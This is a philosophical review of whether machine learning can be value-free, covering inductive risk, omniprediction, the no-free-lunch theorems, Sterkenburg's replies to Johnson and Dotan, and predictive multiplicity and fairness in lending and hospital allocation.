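*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* (Norton 2021) reports Rudner's examples of a drug that might contain a lethal contaminant and the first atom bomb test, which some feared could set off a planet-destroying chain reaction. In both cases, the claim that it is safe to go ahead needs much stronger evidence than a claim that would do no harm if it were wrong. Johnson applies the point to software that recognises human shapes. 75% accuracy would be tolerable if the software switched on office lights, but not if it stopped a car from hitting pedestrians. The threshold formula is an exact version of premise 3, since the probability at which someone should act depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two kinds of error.

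*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes a restriction by the philosopher Heather Douglas that rules out wishful thinking. Under it, values may help to set how much evidence a claim needs but may not count as evidence for or against it. The harm of a wrongful refusal therefore gives the lender a reason to demand better evidence of risk, but not a reason to believe that the applicant will repay.

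In a paper from 2000, Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they accept a conclusion. One of her cases concerns studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline liver slides showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while not counting them makes regulators more likely to permit a harmful one. The labels in a training set often come from judgements like these.

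Norton rejects Rudner's conclusion. He argues that most scientific hypotheses have no foreseeable effect on human welfare. Niels Bohr, for example, could not have considered nuclear weapons when deciding how much evidence his 1913 model of the atom needed. Norton also argues that when a hypothesis does have such effects, scientists weigh them as members of society and not as scientists. The first objection has little force against a tool built to sort applicants or defendants. The second is harder to answer, but it concerns the role in which someone makes the judgement, and a developer who delivers a program that outputs yes or no has set a threshold in either role.

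### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the standard reply to Rudner, which denies premise 5. On this view, scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. Jeffrey saw great difficulties in this view.

Machine learning looks ideal for separating prediction from decision. The lender's model already produces probabilities, so its developer can give them to the credit department and let it set the threshold. Gans proposes the same division of work.

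Rudner had anticipated this argument. According to Johnson, he argued that a scientist who reports a probability p also accepts the hypothesis that p is the right degree of confidence, and can be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that stating a degree of confidence does not amount to accepting a hypothesis. Johnson allows that this answer may fit computers better than people, whose beliefs rarely follow the laws of probability. But she replies that it covers few of the programs in use, since most of them go on to classify cases. She also cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings even when the judges formally make the decision.

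In practice, a model's probabilities are imperfect estimates, and some errors matter more for one decision than for another. A proper scoring rule is a loss function under which no forecast does better on average than the true probability. Squared error and the logarithmic loss are both proper, so both would rank a perfect model first. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) notes that forecasts that deviate from the true probabilities are no longer the best under every proper loss. When two models are both imperfect, two proper rules can rank them in opposite orders.

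Suppose that half of the applicants have a true risk of 10% and the other half a true risk of 50%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast where the true risk is 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Forecast where the true risk is 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Average squared error above the minimum | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Average logarithmic loss above the minimum | 0.010 | 0.042 |

Model B is better by squared error, but model A is better by logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to an event that then happens.

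The models also suit different users. With a threshold of 1/6, both lead to the right decision about everyone. A cautious lender with a threshold of 5% should refuse both halves, but model B would lead it to lend to the first. A lender with a threshold of 55% should lend to both halves, but model A would lead it to refuse the second. Mathematically, a proper scoring rule is a weighted mix of decisions at different thresholds. A developer who prefers the logarithmic rule for an epistemic reason, such as its link to information theory, still favours users whose decisions depend on small risks.

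### One predictor for many loss functions

Jeffrey's reply would be much stronger if developers could build one imperfect predictor that served every user well. Gopalan and colleagues introduced this idea and called it omniprediction. Their motivating example is a prediction that someone has an infectious disease, which might inform a decision about taking a walk outside or working a shift in a nursing home. The developer may not know how harmful errors would be in either case, let alone in uses that nobody has thought of yet.

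Ordinary training handles unequal error costs badly. In an example adapted here to lending, an applicant's probability of default is debts/(debts + income), with both amounts on the same scale. If lending to someone who defaults costs as much as refusing someone who would repay, the best rule refuses applicants whose debts exceed their income. If it costs five times as much, the best rule refuses those whose debts exceed a fifth of their income. Both rules are straight lines on a graph of debts against income, but their slopes differ. A lender that has trained only the first rule cannot obtain the second by shifting its cut-off, because that moves the line without changing its slope.

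An omnipredictor avoids retraining. Let L be a family of loss functions and C a class of benchmark rules. A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L,

E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε.

Here x is the facts about a person, y is the outcome and ε is a small tolerance. The function k gives the action that would have the lowest expected loss if the forecast were the true probability, which is how the lender chooses when it applies its threshold. The inequality guarantees that each user does almost as well as with the best benchmark rule for that user's own losses.

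The true probabilities would satisfy this for any L and C, but nobody knows them. Gopalan and colleagues showed that a multicalibrated predictor satisfies it for a broad family of convex losses, roughly those in which each further step away from the best action adds at least as much loss as the one before. A predictor is multicalibrated if its forecasts are calibrated within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. Researchers first proposed multicalibration as a standard of fairness.

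Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) report in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* that one earlier method for achieving this guarantee needed data in proportion to 1/ε¹⁰, whereas training for a single loss needs only 1/ε². For a tolerance of 0.1, that is 10 billion against 100, ignoring constants. They reduced the requirement to near that of training for a single loss, for a family that includes all bounded proper losses. A developer with a fixed set of records can therefore often train without specifying how serious each kind of error is and lose very little, which supports Jeffrey.

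However, the strength of the guarantee depends on the benchmark rules. Gopalan and colleagues describe a population in which three yes-or-no facts determine each person's outcome, which is positive when none or exactly two of them hold. No weighted sum of the facts correlates with the outcome, so a forecast of 50% for everyone counts as multicalibrated for linear formulas. Yet a rule that predicts a positive outcome when at least two facts hold is right in six of the eight possible cases.

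Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor need not be right even on average. Suppose half of all borrowers default, in a pattern too intricate for any benchmark rule to detect even partly. Forecasting 50% for everyone then does as well as the benchmarks. Raising the forecast to 100% for exactly those who will default, while leaving the rest at 50%, moves no forecast further from the truth, so the guarantee still holds, but the average forecast rises to 75%. A lender that used these forecasts to estimate how many borrowers will default would overestimate the number by half. Stronger guarantees rule this out, and Casacuberta and colleagues show that one of them requires a form of calibration.

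The family of loss functions also needs limits when forecasts come one at a time and the future may not resemble the past. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, prove that no forecaster can then do well on all bounded proper losses at once, even compared with only two simple benchmarks. Such losses can jump at any threshold, and in the worst case there turns out to be a threshold at which one benchmark made no mistakes while the forecaster made many. If each forecast can lose at most one point, the forecaster's expected loss across 12,000 forecasts is then at least 1,000 points more than the benchmark's. For a smaller family that includes squared error and the logarithmic loss, Liu and colleagues give a method whose excess loss grows only about as fast as the cube root of the number of forecasts. A lender with a stable population faces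 an easier problem, but a developer who promises forecasts that suit every possible user is promising too much.

Omnipredictors may also have to be more complicated than the rules they are compared with. In the example of debts and income, no single linear formula is best for all cost ratios. A lender that needs a simple scorecard, perhaps to explain refusals, must choose a cost ratio before training.

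### Where values enter the pipeline

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, names Karaca and Biddle among those who have connected machine learning with the debate about values in science. Karaca (2021) examined models that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. He argued that developers of these models have to make social value judgements when they set the error costs used in training. On his view, developers must therefore assess inductive risk while they are building the model.

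Omniprediction weakens Karaca's argument where its guarantee applies, because the developer can train the model first and let users decide later how much weight to give each kind of error. His argument still holds for a developer who builds those weights into a classifier, including by training it for plain accuracy.

Biddle (2022) made a broader case, using tools that predict reoffending as his example. He argued that developing such a tool involves a series of decisions with trade-offs between goals, and that how people settle those trade-offs reflects their values. Letting a judge set the threshold instead of the developer removes only one of these decisions from development. Someone still has to choose rearrest or some other record as the measure of reoffending, and decide which defendants and which facts to include.

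A defender of value-free inference can accept all this. Johnson notes that both sides let values decide which problems to study, but disagree about whether gaps in the evidence leave room for values in inference itself. But this defence supports only the claim that a model can be neutral given its target, population, inputs and loss function. The hospital's tool met that standard reasonably well, since its scores were calibrated for cost for both Black and white patients. Even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients, whatever threshold the hospital chose.

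## Whether gaps in the evidence must be filled by values

Even after the lender has settled its target, population, inputs and loss function, more than one rule for predicting who defaults will fit its records. Many critics of value-free machine learning infer that the lender must use values to choose among these rules, and premise 4 of the argument from multiplicity depends on that inference. The inference needs defending, because the lender could instead choose using factual beliefs about borrowers or a random number.

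### Underdetermination and the value-free ideal

Evidence underdetermines a conclusion when it also fits other, incompatible conclusions. Suppose a lender's records show that all borrowers with debts below 30% of income repaid their loans and all those with debts above 50% defaulted, and the records include no one in between. A rule that refuses everyone above 35% and a rule that refuses everyone above 45% both fit these records perfectly, but only the first would refuse an applicant at 40%.

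More records might settle that case, but Johnson raises a deeper problem. For any theory that fits the evidence, someone can describe a rival under which the first theory is false but the evidence is the same. The lender's records, for example, cannot rule out that borrowers will start behaving differently tomorrow. Johnson traces the problem to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Assuming that the future will resemble the past hardly helps, because it could do so in many ways, just as both cut-offs continue the pattern in the records. Anyone who generalises from limited data therefore needs assumptions that the data do not supply, which Johnson calls canons of inference.

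The value-free ideal is a view about which of these assumptions are acceptable. Its defenders allow values to influence which questions scientists study and how people use the answers. But they allow only epistemic values to influence inference, meaning qualities that make a theory more likely to be true. The ideal concerns what is possible in principle, so examples of biased scientists do not refute it.

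The standard list of epistemic values comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977):

- **Accuracy:** the theory agrees with observations.
- **Consistency:** it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories in other fields.
- **Scope:** it explains more than it was originally meant to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated.
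- **Fruitfulness:** it leads to new findings.

Kuhn thought of these as values that influence a choice, not as rules that determine it. They can also conflict. For example, a lender that adds terms to its formula may make it more accurate but less simple.

### Longino's rival list

In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino doubts that Kuhn's criteria are purely epistemic. She sets them beside a list she draws from feminist writing about science: empirical adequacy, novelty, ontological heterogeneity, mutuality of interaction, applicability to human needs, and diffusion of power. Empirical adequacy is much the same as Kuhn's accuracy. A theory has ontological heterogeneity if it gives different kinds of things equal standing rather than treating them all as versions of one standard kind.

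Some items on the two lists conflict. A theory that breaks with accepted theories does badly on consistency but well on novelty. Longino argues that if the accepted theories have overlooked women, or treated male superiority as natural, then preferring consistency helps to preserve that picture. The preference for novelty has an openly political motive, but on her view the preference for consistency isn't politically neutral either.

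Simplicity and heterogeneity conflict in a similar way. A lender faces this conflict when it decides whether to fit one formula to all applicants or to treat self-employed people separately. One formula is simpler, and it will predict well if self-employed people and employees have trouble repaying for the same reasons. If they don't, the more complicated model will predict better.

This supports Longino's claim that simplicity is not a sign of truth in every context. It does not yet show that social values must decide between the two models, because the lender can test both on held-out loans. A criterion that is reliable only in some settings can still be epistemic in those settings.

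### Johnson's two arguments

Johnson finds two arguments in Longino's work and applies both to machine learning. One, the *justification argument*, concerns the reasons for adopting one canon over another. A developer may choose a model with a fixed form because it is simple, or one whose form can grow with the data because it is flexible. A developer who is asked why simplicity should matter more in a given case will probably mention what the program is for and where people will use it. Those are partly social and political matters, so Johnson concludes that the choice of canon is value-laden, even if the canon itself sounds epistemic.

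The developer could defend simplicity by citing another epistemic value, but that value would need a defence too. Johnson sees an impossible regress here. In a footnote, she suggests that people have to stop justifying somewhere, and that stopping is a pragmatic decision that depends on non-epistemic values. She offers this as a way someone might complete the argument, not as a finished proof.

Her *constitutive argument* concerns what a canon amounts to in a particular setting, whatever the reasons for adopting it. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1992. The clinical trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research on driving found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose. Many women who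 took the drug at night still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving.

Johnson argues that the researchers took the male body as the standard case, which kept their theory simple. In a society that already treated men as the standard, the preference for simplicity brought that social ranking into the science, whether or not anyone intended it.

The example shows that an apparently neutral preference can hide a social assumption. But that assumption was false, and a trial comparing men and women could have shown this. Researchers who cared only about the truth already had a reason to run one. Social values may explain why nobody did so for so long, but evidence alone was enough to correct the mistake.

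Johnson also gives a more general reason. Which canons lead to the truth depends on what the world is like, and human values have shaped the world, so she argues that those values influence which canons work. This is true as a claim about causes. Discrimination may be one reason why some groups have lower incomes, and a model that uses income will pick up its effects. But a lender can accept the income figures as fact without endorsing the values that helped produce those incomes.

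### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Critics can reply that arguments based on drugs or courtrooms hold only for politically sensitive subjects. In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) therefore looks for an argument that holds for any subject and does not depend on human weakness. She bases it on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s.

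Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal that may or may not be tasty, and the same counting works for loans. Suppose three yes-or-no facts describe each applicant, so that there are eight kinds of applicant, and each kind either always defaults or always repays. The lender's records cover six of the kinds. The other two could behave in four ways:

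| What the two unseen kinds do | Errors of a model that predicts default for both | Errors of a model that predicts repayment for the first kind and default for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Both default | 0 | 1 |
| First defaults, second repays | 1 | 2 |
| First repays, second defaults | 1 | 0 |
| Both repay | 2 | 1 |

Averaged over the four possibilities, each model gets one of the two kinds wrong. So does every other model, whatever its developer learned from the six kinds in the records. In general, for yes-or-no outcomes and a plain count of errors,

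E[error of A(S) on cases outside S] = 1/2,

where S is any training set that leaves some cases out, A is any learning method, and A(S) is the model that the method produces from S. The average gives equal weight to every way in which the world might assign outcomes to cases. With other loss functions the result can fail.

Dotan's argument has three steps:

1. Without assumptions about the problem, expected accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another.
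2. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, matter because they promise accuracy. They therefore cannot break the tie without some further justification.
3. Non-epistemic values are the natural candidates to fill the gap.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends entirely on the equal weights. If every assignment of outcomes to unseen cases is equally likely, the next new kind of applicant has a 50% chance of defaulting, even if a thousand similar kinds have all defaulted. All learning methods are equally good under this assumption because, as earlier critics cited by Sterkenburg and Grünwald pointed out, it describes a universe "in which learning is impossible".

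Equal weights also involve assumptions, because someone has to choose the categories, and that choice changes the probabilities. If the possible outcomes are "default" and "repay", equal weights make the chance of default 1/2. If they are "default", "repay late" and "repay on time", equal weights make it 1/3.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the theorems are not limited to the uniform case. Roughly, as many ways of weighting the possibilities favour method A over method B as favour B over A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer a version of this argument that Wolpert made in 1996. They point out that it gives every weighting equal weight, so the objection to the uniform assumption applies to the weightings too. They add that it was up to Wolpert to justify the uniform assumption, not up to his critics to prove a different one.

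A weaker theorem holds without any such weighting. Every method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method would do well. In one textbook version, where the training set contains at most half of the possible cases, every method has an expected error of at least 1/4 in some situation where another method makes no errors. No method is best in every situation, so each one needs an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others.

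Sterkenburg grants that this is enough for the first of Dotan's steps. He regards it as a more precise statement of ordinary underdetermination, whereas Dotan considers her challenge distinct from Hume's. Either way, the weaker theorem proves only that a learning method needs assumptions and does not restrict where they come from.

### Assumptions that people hold because they believe them

Sterkenburg's main reply to Johnson and Dotan is that a developer can make an assumption because it seems true of the subject. In an example he adapts from the philosopher John Norton, a chemist finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and concludes that all samples of that salt have it. One sample would be poor evidence on its own, but the chemist also accepts Haüy's principle, that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. If the chemist is 95% sure of the principle, and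 the sample does not change that, the conclusion is at least 95% probable. The assumption fills the gap between one sample and all samples, and the chemist makes it because of a belief about crystals.

Lenders can reason in the same way. A lender might consider only models in which higher debts never reduce the predicted risk, other things being equal, because it believes debt works that way. The belief may be wrong or unproven by the lender's records, but it is not a view about what is good or fair. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, likewise argues that machine learning must draw on concepts or theory to make any inference.

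Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning method as something that takes in only data. Many standard methods also need a second input, the class of models to search. The simplest such method selects the model in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training records, and mathematicians can prove that it works well relative to the class. For a list of |H| rules and n independent records from one population, the selected rule's true error rate exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

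2√(ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If the lender has 80,000 training loans and a list of 1,000 rules, and δ is 5%, the limit is 1.6 percentage points. With a million rules it is 2.1 points.

This weakens the second of Dotan's steps. A shorter list gives a better guarantee, so accuracy is enough to justify simplicity in this sense. The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it does not ensure that the list contains a good rule. In a world without patterns, even the best rule would do little better than chance on new kinds of applicant. To draw up a promising list, the lender must rely on its beliefs about borrowers.

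Johnson could ask what justifies those beliefs, then what justifies that justification, and so on. Sterkenburg accepts that if Hume was right, this regress has no secure end. Non-epistemic values would not provide one either. If they could ultimately justify generalising from past cases to future ones, they would have solved Hume's problem. A lender's concern for poor applicants may be an excellent reason to lend to them, but it isn't evidence that they will repay. Johnson also suggests that stopping the regress is itself a value-laden decision. Sterkenburg replies that this presupposes a theory of justification on which designers have to make such a decision.

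### Reading handwritten digits

Sterkenburg tests his account on a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The input was an image of 16 by 16 pixels, and the output was one of the digits 0 to 9. The training images came from postcodes on letters that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York.

The team built knowledge about shapes into the network. A detail that helps to identify a digit in one part of an image, such as the end of a stroke, is likely to help elsewhere too, and a 7 remains a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. So the network applied the same small detectors all over the image, a design called a convolutional network. A detector that examines patches of 5 by 5 pixels, for instance, needs only 25 weights if it uses the same ones at all 64 positions, rather than 1,600 if each position has its own. Sharing weights also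 kept the class of possible models small, which the team expected to improve accuracy on new images.

But these beliefs did not determine the whole design. In theory, training should find the weights that misread the fewest digits. No formula gives those weights, so LeCun and colleagues used a method that improves the weights in small steps. This method requires a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, but a count of misread digits stays constant and then jumps. So they minimised the average squared error of the network's ten outputs instead. They also had to choose a mathematical function for the network's units and a range for its random starting weights.

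They had some epistemic reasons for these choices, but not enough to single out one option as the best, so they also chose on the basis of convenience and limited computing power. Theorists who study the method have similarly mixed reasons for assuming that the training images are independent samples from one fixed population. This is sometimes a reasonable belief, but they also assume it because it makes the mathematics easier.

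Sterkenburg agrees with Johnson that non-epistemic considerations inevitably enter the design of learning algorithms, but not that epistemic reasons reduce to them. He reaches his conclusion by looking at how people build such systems, not from underdetermination alone. He also concedes that his account leaves out most of a real project. For example, the decision to automate mail sorting affects the people who used to do it, and the choice of loss cannot always be separated from the choice of problem. He is less sure that the account fits present-day deep learning, because the networks are now so large that their design restricts the possible models much less, and the inductive bias seems to come partly from the training procedure.

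### Values as causes and values as reasons

The two sides in this dispute don't always mean the same thing by "value-laden". Ward (2021) argued that many such disagreements become clearer once people specify how a value is supposed to bear on a choice. A later chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, distinguishes four senses of the term.

A value can be a *justifying reason*, which supports a choice whether or not the person had it in mind, or a *motivating reason*, which is why the person made the choice. Ward imagines a man who becomes vegetarian to fit in with his friends. Concern for animals justifies his decision but does not motivate it. A value can also be a *cause*. Suppose a mother who wants to save money lists the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter, and her son picks the cutest of them. Her wish to save money affects his choice, although it is not his reason.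 Finally, a value can be an *affected good*, something people care about that a choice helps or harms.

The choice of random seed is a good test of these distinctions. Suppose a developer at the lender sets the seed to 17, when 18 would have produced an equally accurate model that treats some applicants differently.

| Sense of "value-laden" | Does it apply to choosing 17 over 18? |
|---|---|
| Justifying reason | No, as long as nobody knows how the two models differ |
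| Motivating reason | No, the developer had no reason to prefer 17 |
| Cause | Only in that values led the lender to build a model at all |
| Affected good | Yes, because the choice changes who gets a loan |

Sterkenburg considers both causal senses too easy to satisfy. Someone's values influence every machine-learning project, and every project that people use has effects they care about. Calling an algorithm value-laden in these senses is true but does not distinguish it from any other. A value judgement requires a value to act as a reason, so the seed's effects on applicants, though they matter a great deal, do not make typing 17 a value judgement.

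Ward discusses a general version of this point, which the philosopher P. D. Magnus calls the randomizer reply. Many philosophers argue that where epistemic considerations leave a choice open, non-epistemic values must settle it. The reply is that a scientist could always flip a coin. Machine learning developers already let a random number settle such choices in almost every training run.

However, randomising removes values only from the selection itself. Someone still decides whether to hold a draw and which options to include. A developer might have a financial reason for limiting the draw to two models, such as the cost of training a third, or a moral reason for randomising, such as giving every applicant the same chance. A developer who leaves the software's default seed in place may have neither kind of reason, but could still be responsible for the result.

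### Whether every practical reason is a value

When the data do not settle a question, values do not necessarily have to settle it. Beliefs about the subject can narrow the options, and chance can select among the rest. The weaker claim that some pragmatic choices are unavoidable in practice still holds, because anyone who builds a working system has limited time, money and computing power, and will settle some questions for reasons unrelated to the truth.

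Philosophers disagree about whether such choices count as value judgements. According to Sterkenburg, Henschen distinguishes pragmatic and conventional reasons from values, while Brown objects that pragmatic considerations are "no less problematic" than other non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg leaves the question open. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal in machine learning "dead and buried", but takes this as its starting point and acknowledges that philosophers of science still debate the ideal.

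Part of the disagreement is about words, and it matters less once the particular choice is clear. It is hard to identify an ethical or political question that LeCun's team answered when it picked one smooth function over another for the units of its network. But a developer might stop training a credit model after one day to save electricity, knowing that another day would reduce errors about self-employed applicants. That choice is ethical, even if the developer calls it practical, because the developer is weighing the lender's costs against those applicants' chances of getting a loan.

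Premise 4 of the argument from multiplicity is therefore too strong if it means that developers choose every model on the basis of ethical or political values. A developer may prefer one of several tied models for ethical reasons, for practical reasons or for no reason, and one cannot tell which from the tie alone.

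## Choosing among equally accurate models: fairness and arbitrary decisions

Suppose the lender has two models that are each 90% accurate, and one would refuse an applicant whom the other would accept. A developer who trained only one of them might never learn of the disagreement. Once the developer knows about both, keeping either model is a decision, and the applicant can reasonably ask for the reason.

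### Unconsidered choices and deliberate lotteries

Black and colleagues call the selection of a model arbitrary if nobody thought about it, perhaps because nobody knew there was a choice. They call it random if someone deliberately left it to chance. A developer who runs the training program with its default seed and deploys the result has made an arbitrary choice. One who trains 50 models, confirms that they are equally accurate and draws one by lot has made a random choice. A developer can also choose for a reason, for example by picking the model that relies least on facts that applicants cannot change.

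Using the model trained with the default seed can give an applicant the same chance of a loan as picking a model by lottery. Black and colleagues still prefer the lottery because someone is accountable for the decision to use it. They quote Perry and Zarsky, who write that "the decision to opt for chance must be reasoned". A developer who holds a lottery must also collect the equally accurate models first, and may then notice that some refuse far more women than others do.

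Jain and colleagues use "arbitrary" differently. They call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, so no near-best model is arbitrary, however carelessly someone picked it. They think relying on one such model can still be unfair for other reasons, such as its repeated use on a large scale.

### What a refused applicant can demand

Lenders have traditionally justified a refusal by pointing to the model's accuracy. Black and colleagues argue that this justification worked only because people assumed a single most accurate model existed. When two models are equally accurate, accuracy explains why the lender rejected worse models but not why it used this one to assess the applicant.

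US credit law does little to make lenders justify their choice among equally accurate models. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) require a lender to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. A lender might tell an applicant that her income was too low. It does not have to say why it chose a model that gives income so much weight, unless someone shows that the model disadvantages a protected group. If the lender had used another model with the same predictions, it might have cited a reason that she could do more about, such as her recent use of credit.

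The disagreement can be large in practice. In a study of 500,000 credit files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points across the three US credit bureaus (reported by Citron and Pasquale, cited by Black and colleagues). If the bureaus have similar information and are about equally accurate, much of that difference is probably predictive multiplicity.

Ganesh and colleagues, in their study of how arbitrariness harms individuals, add that people whose predictions vary from model to model find it hard to plan. A job applicant cannot learn from past results which applications deserve the most effort. If she follows advice on how to raise her score, the next model update may make that effort useless. Several studies they cite find that predictions vary more between models for some demographic groups than for others. Ganesh and colleagues argue that in Canada a greater burden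 of this kind on a protected group could count as employment discrimination.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose view Black and colleagues dispute, deny that a single arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone. They argue that a lender that uses a poor procedure mainly harms itself, and that it has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently. Refusing someone because of her race does wrong her, but because the reason is bad, not because the decision is arbitrary. They think arbitrariness becomes a serious moral problem when one system excludes the same person everywhere.

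Suppose that 30% of the equally accurate models would accept an applicant, and she applies to ten lenders. If each lender independently picks one of these models at random, the probability that all ten refuse her is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten use the same randomly picked model, the probability is 70%. The second case is plausible, since Ganesh and colleagues report that the recruitment company HireVue serves more than a third of the hundred largest US firms.

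Black and colleagues reply that the two credit statutes guard against careless decisions whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere. The statutes are good evidence of what legislators wanted, but they do not show that applicants have a moral right to a well-chosen model. Legislators may require explanations for other reasons, such as letting people correct mistakes in their files. Creel and Hellman's argument is also weaker for public bodies, where a single arbitrary choice can shut a person out everywhere. A prisoner in Catalonia, for example, cannot take his case to a different prison system if RisCanvi overestimates his risk.

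Suppose the lender replaces model A with an equally accurate model B because B refuses fewer Black applicants. A white applicant who would have got a loan under A but is refused under B may complain that the lender took his loan away. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the legal scholar Kim answers that building a model involves so many choices that no single correct model exists before the developer considers race. The applicant therefore cannot necessarily claim that he was entitled to A's decision.

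Kim's reasoning also limits what other applicants can demand. If nobody is entitled to model A, a Black applicant whom model B rejects is not entitled to A either, or to a third model that would accept her. At most, applicants are entitled to a defensible way of choosing between models, and whether it is defensible depends partly on how much the choice matters for different groups.

### How much accuracy fairness costs

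Rodolfa and colleagues (2021) studied real applications in areas such as criminal justice, housing and education, and showed that developers could reduce differences between groups without losing accuracy. Black and colleagues cite this as evidence against the assumption, which developers often make, that a fairer model must be less accurate.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) asked in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* how much a developer gains by searching for a fair model rather than picking a near-best one at random. They started from the Bayes-optimal predictions, which they estimated with a standard statistical model, and treated every possible set of yes-or-no answers for the people in the data as a separate model. Changing one of these predictions again loses |2p − 1| of a correct prediction on average, where p is the person's probability of a positive outcome. The fairest model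 within a given margin is the one that closes the gap between groups with the smallest total loss.

That loss of accuracy can be small. Suppose the lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants and accepts 300 of the men and 250 of the women. A developer can equalise the numbers at 275 by refusing the 25 accepted men with the lowest chance of repaying and accepting the 25 refused women with the highest. If these 50 applicants' chances of repaying are on average 2 percentage points from 50%, each change lowers the expected number of correct predictions by an average of 0.04. All 50 changes lower it by two in 1,000, or 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

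Dai and colleagues applied this to three standard data sets. They measured fairness as the gap in positive predictions between men and women for German Credit and Adult, and between people over and under 60 for Heritage Health.

| Data set | People | Accuracy given up to remove the gap | Share of predictions that a random model changes, with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Under 0.5 points | 12% |
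| Heritage Health | 184,308 | Under 0.5 points | 5% |
| Adult (US incomes) | 46,443 | Slightly over 2 points | 7% |

Random draws did much worse than deliberate search. On German Credit, Dai and colleagues calculate that choosing the fairest of 40 models drawn at random from within a 2-point margin would shrink the gap by 46%, whereas a deliberate search removed it entirely while giving up 0.4 points. On Heritage Health, drawing from all possible models achieved little, but drawing only from linear models worked better.

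The random models weren't more accurate in return. Dai and colleagues prove that, in a large data set and with a small enough margin, the average model in the set is less accurate than the best model by nearly the whole margin. There are vastly more ways to make many changes to the best model than to make a few, so almost all the models in a 2-point set are close to 2 points below the best. A random draw therefore loses nearly 2 points of accuracy, mostly through changes that don't improve fairness.

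The gains in fairness come with some loss of accuracy, but often too little for a lender to detect. On German Credit, the fairest model lost 0.4 points of accuracy and changed the predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Since at least 3.3% of all predictions changed, the standard error of a difference in accuracy over 1,000 people is at least √(0.033/1,000), or about 0.6 points, which is larger than the loss.

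These figures are better read as an upper limit than a forecast. The search can pick any set of answers, including sets that no normal training method would produce. It also uses each person's sex or age to decide whose answer to change, which ECOA forbids lenders to do. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which models that looked less discriminatory on test data became more discriminatory in use.

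The results weaken a developer's excuse that they made no judgement about fairness. That may be true if they never compared the equally accurate models. But a developer who knows that giving up 0.4 points of accuracy would close the gap, and chooses not to, has judged that the accuracy matters more.

### When there are more qualified people than places

A lender can in principle accept everyone who is likely to repay, but an employer with ten vacancies or a hospital programme with 100 places has to turn qualified people away. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain and colleagues argue that in such cases we should compare sets of selected people instead of models. There are over 3.2 million ways to pick ten people from 25 qualified applicants, and all are equally good if the employer cares only about filling its vacancies with qualified people.

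The number remains huge when the selection includes mistakes. Let n be the number of candidates, n′ the number who are qualified, k the number of places and k′ the number of qualified people selected. The number of selections with the same success rate is

C(n′, k′) · C(n − n′, k − k′),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b people from a. With 100 candidates, half of them qualified, and 25 places of which 21 go to qualified people, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹. A Rashomon set may contain only a few of these selections, because every model in it ranks candidates by similar facts and the employer then takes the top k.

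Jain and colleagues tested this on a partly synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues used. They ran 250 simulations with 1,000 patients each. In one setting, there were places for 25% of the patients, and 32% qualified because they had at least two chronic conditions in the following year. Jain and colleagues generated near-best models by using different sets of facts, resampling the training data, shuffling its order, and adjusting the weights of trained networks. Each of these four methods produced roughly 1,000 models or more, but shuffling and adjusting weights led to only 75 and 54 different selections of patients, respectively.

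The selections were very similar. In the same setting, two of them gave a random patient the same result 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 80% for two selections drawn from all those with equal success rates. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients were in no selection. These patients would not benefit from more hospitals drawing their own model at random, because no model selects them.

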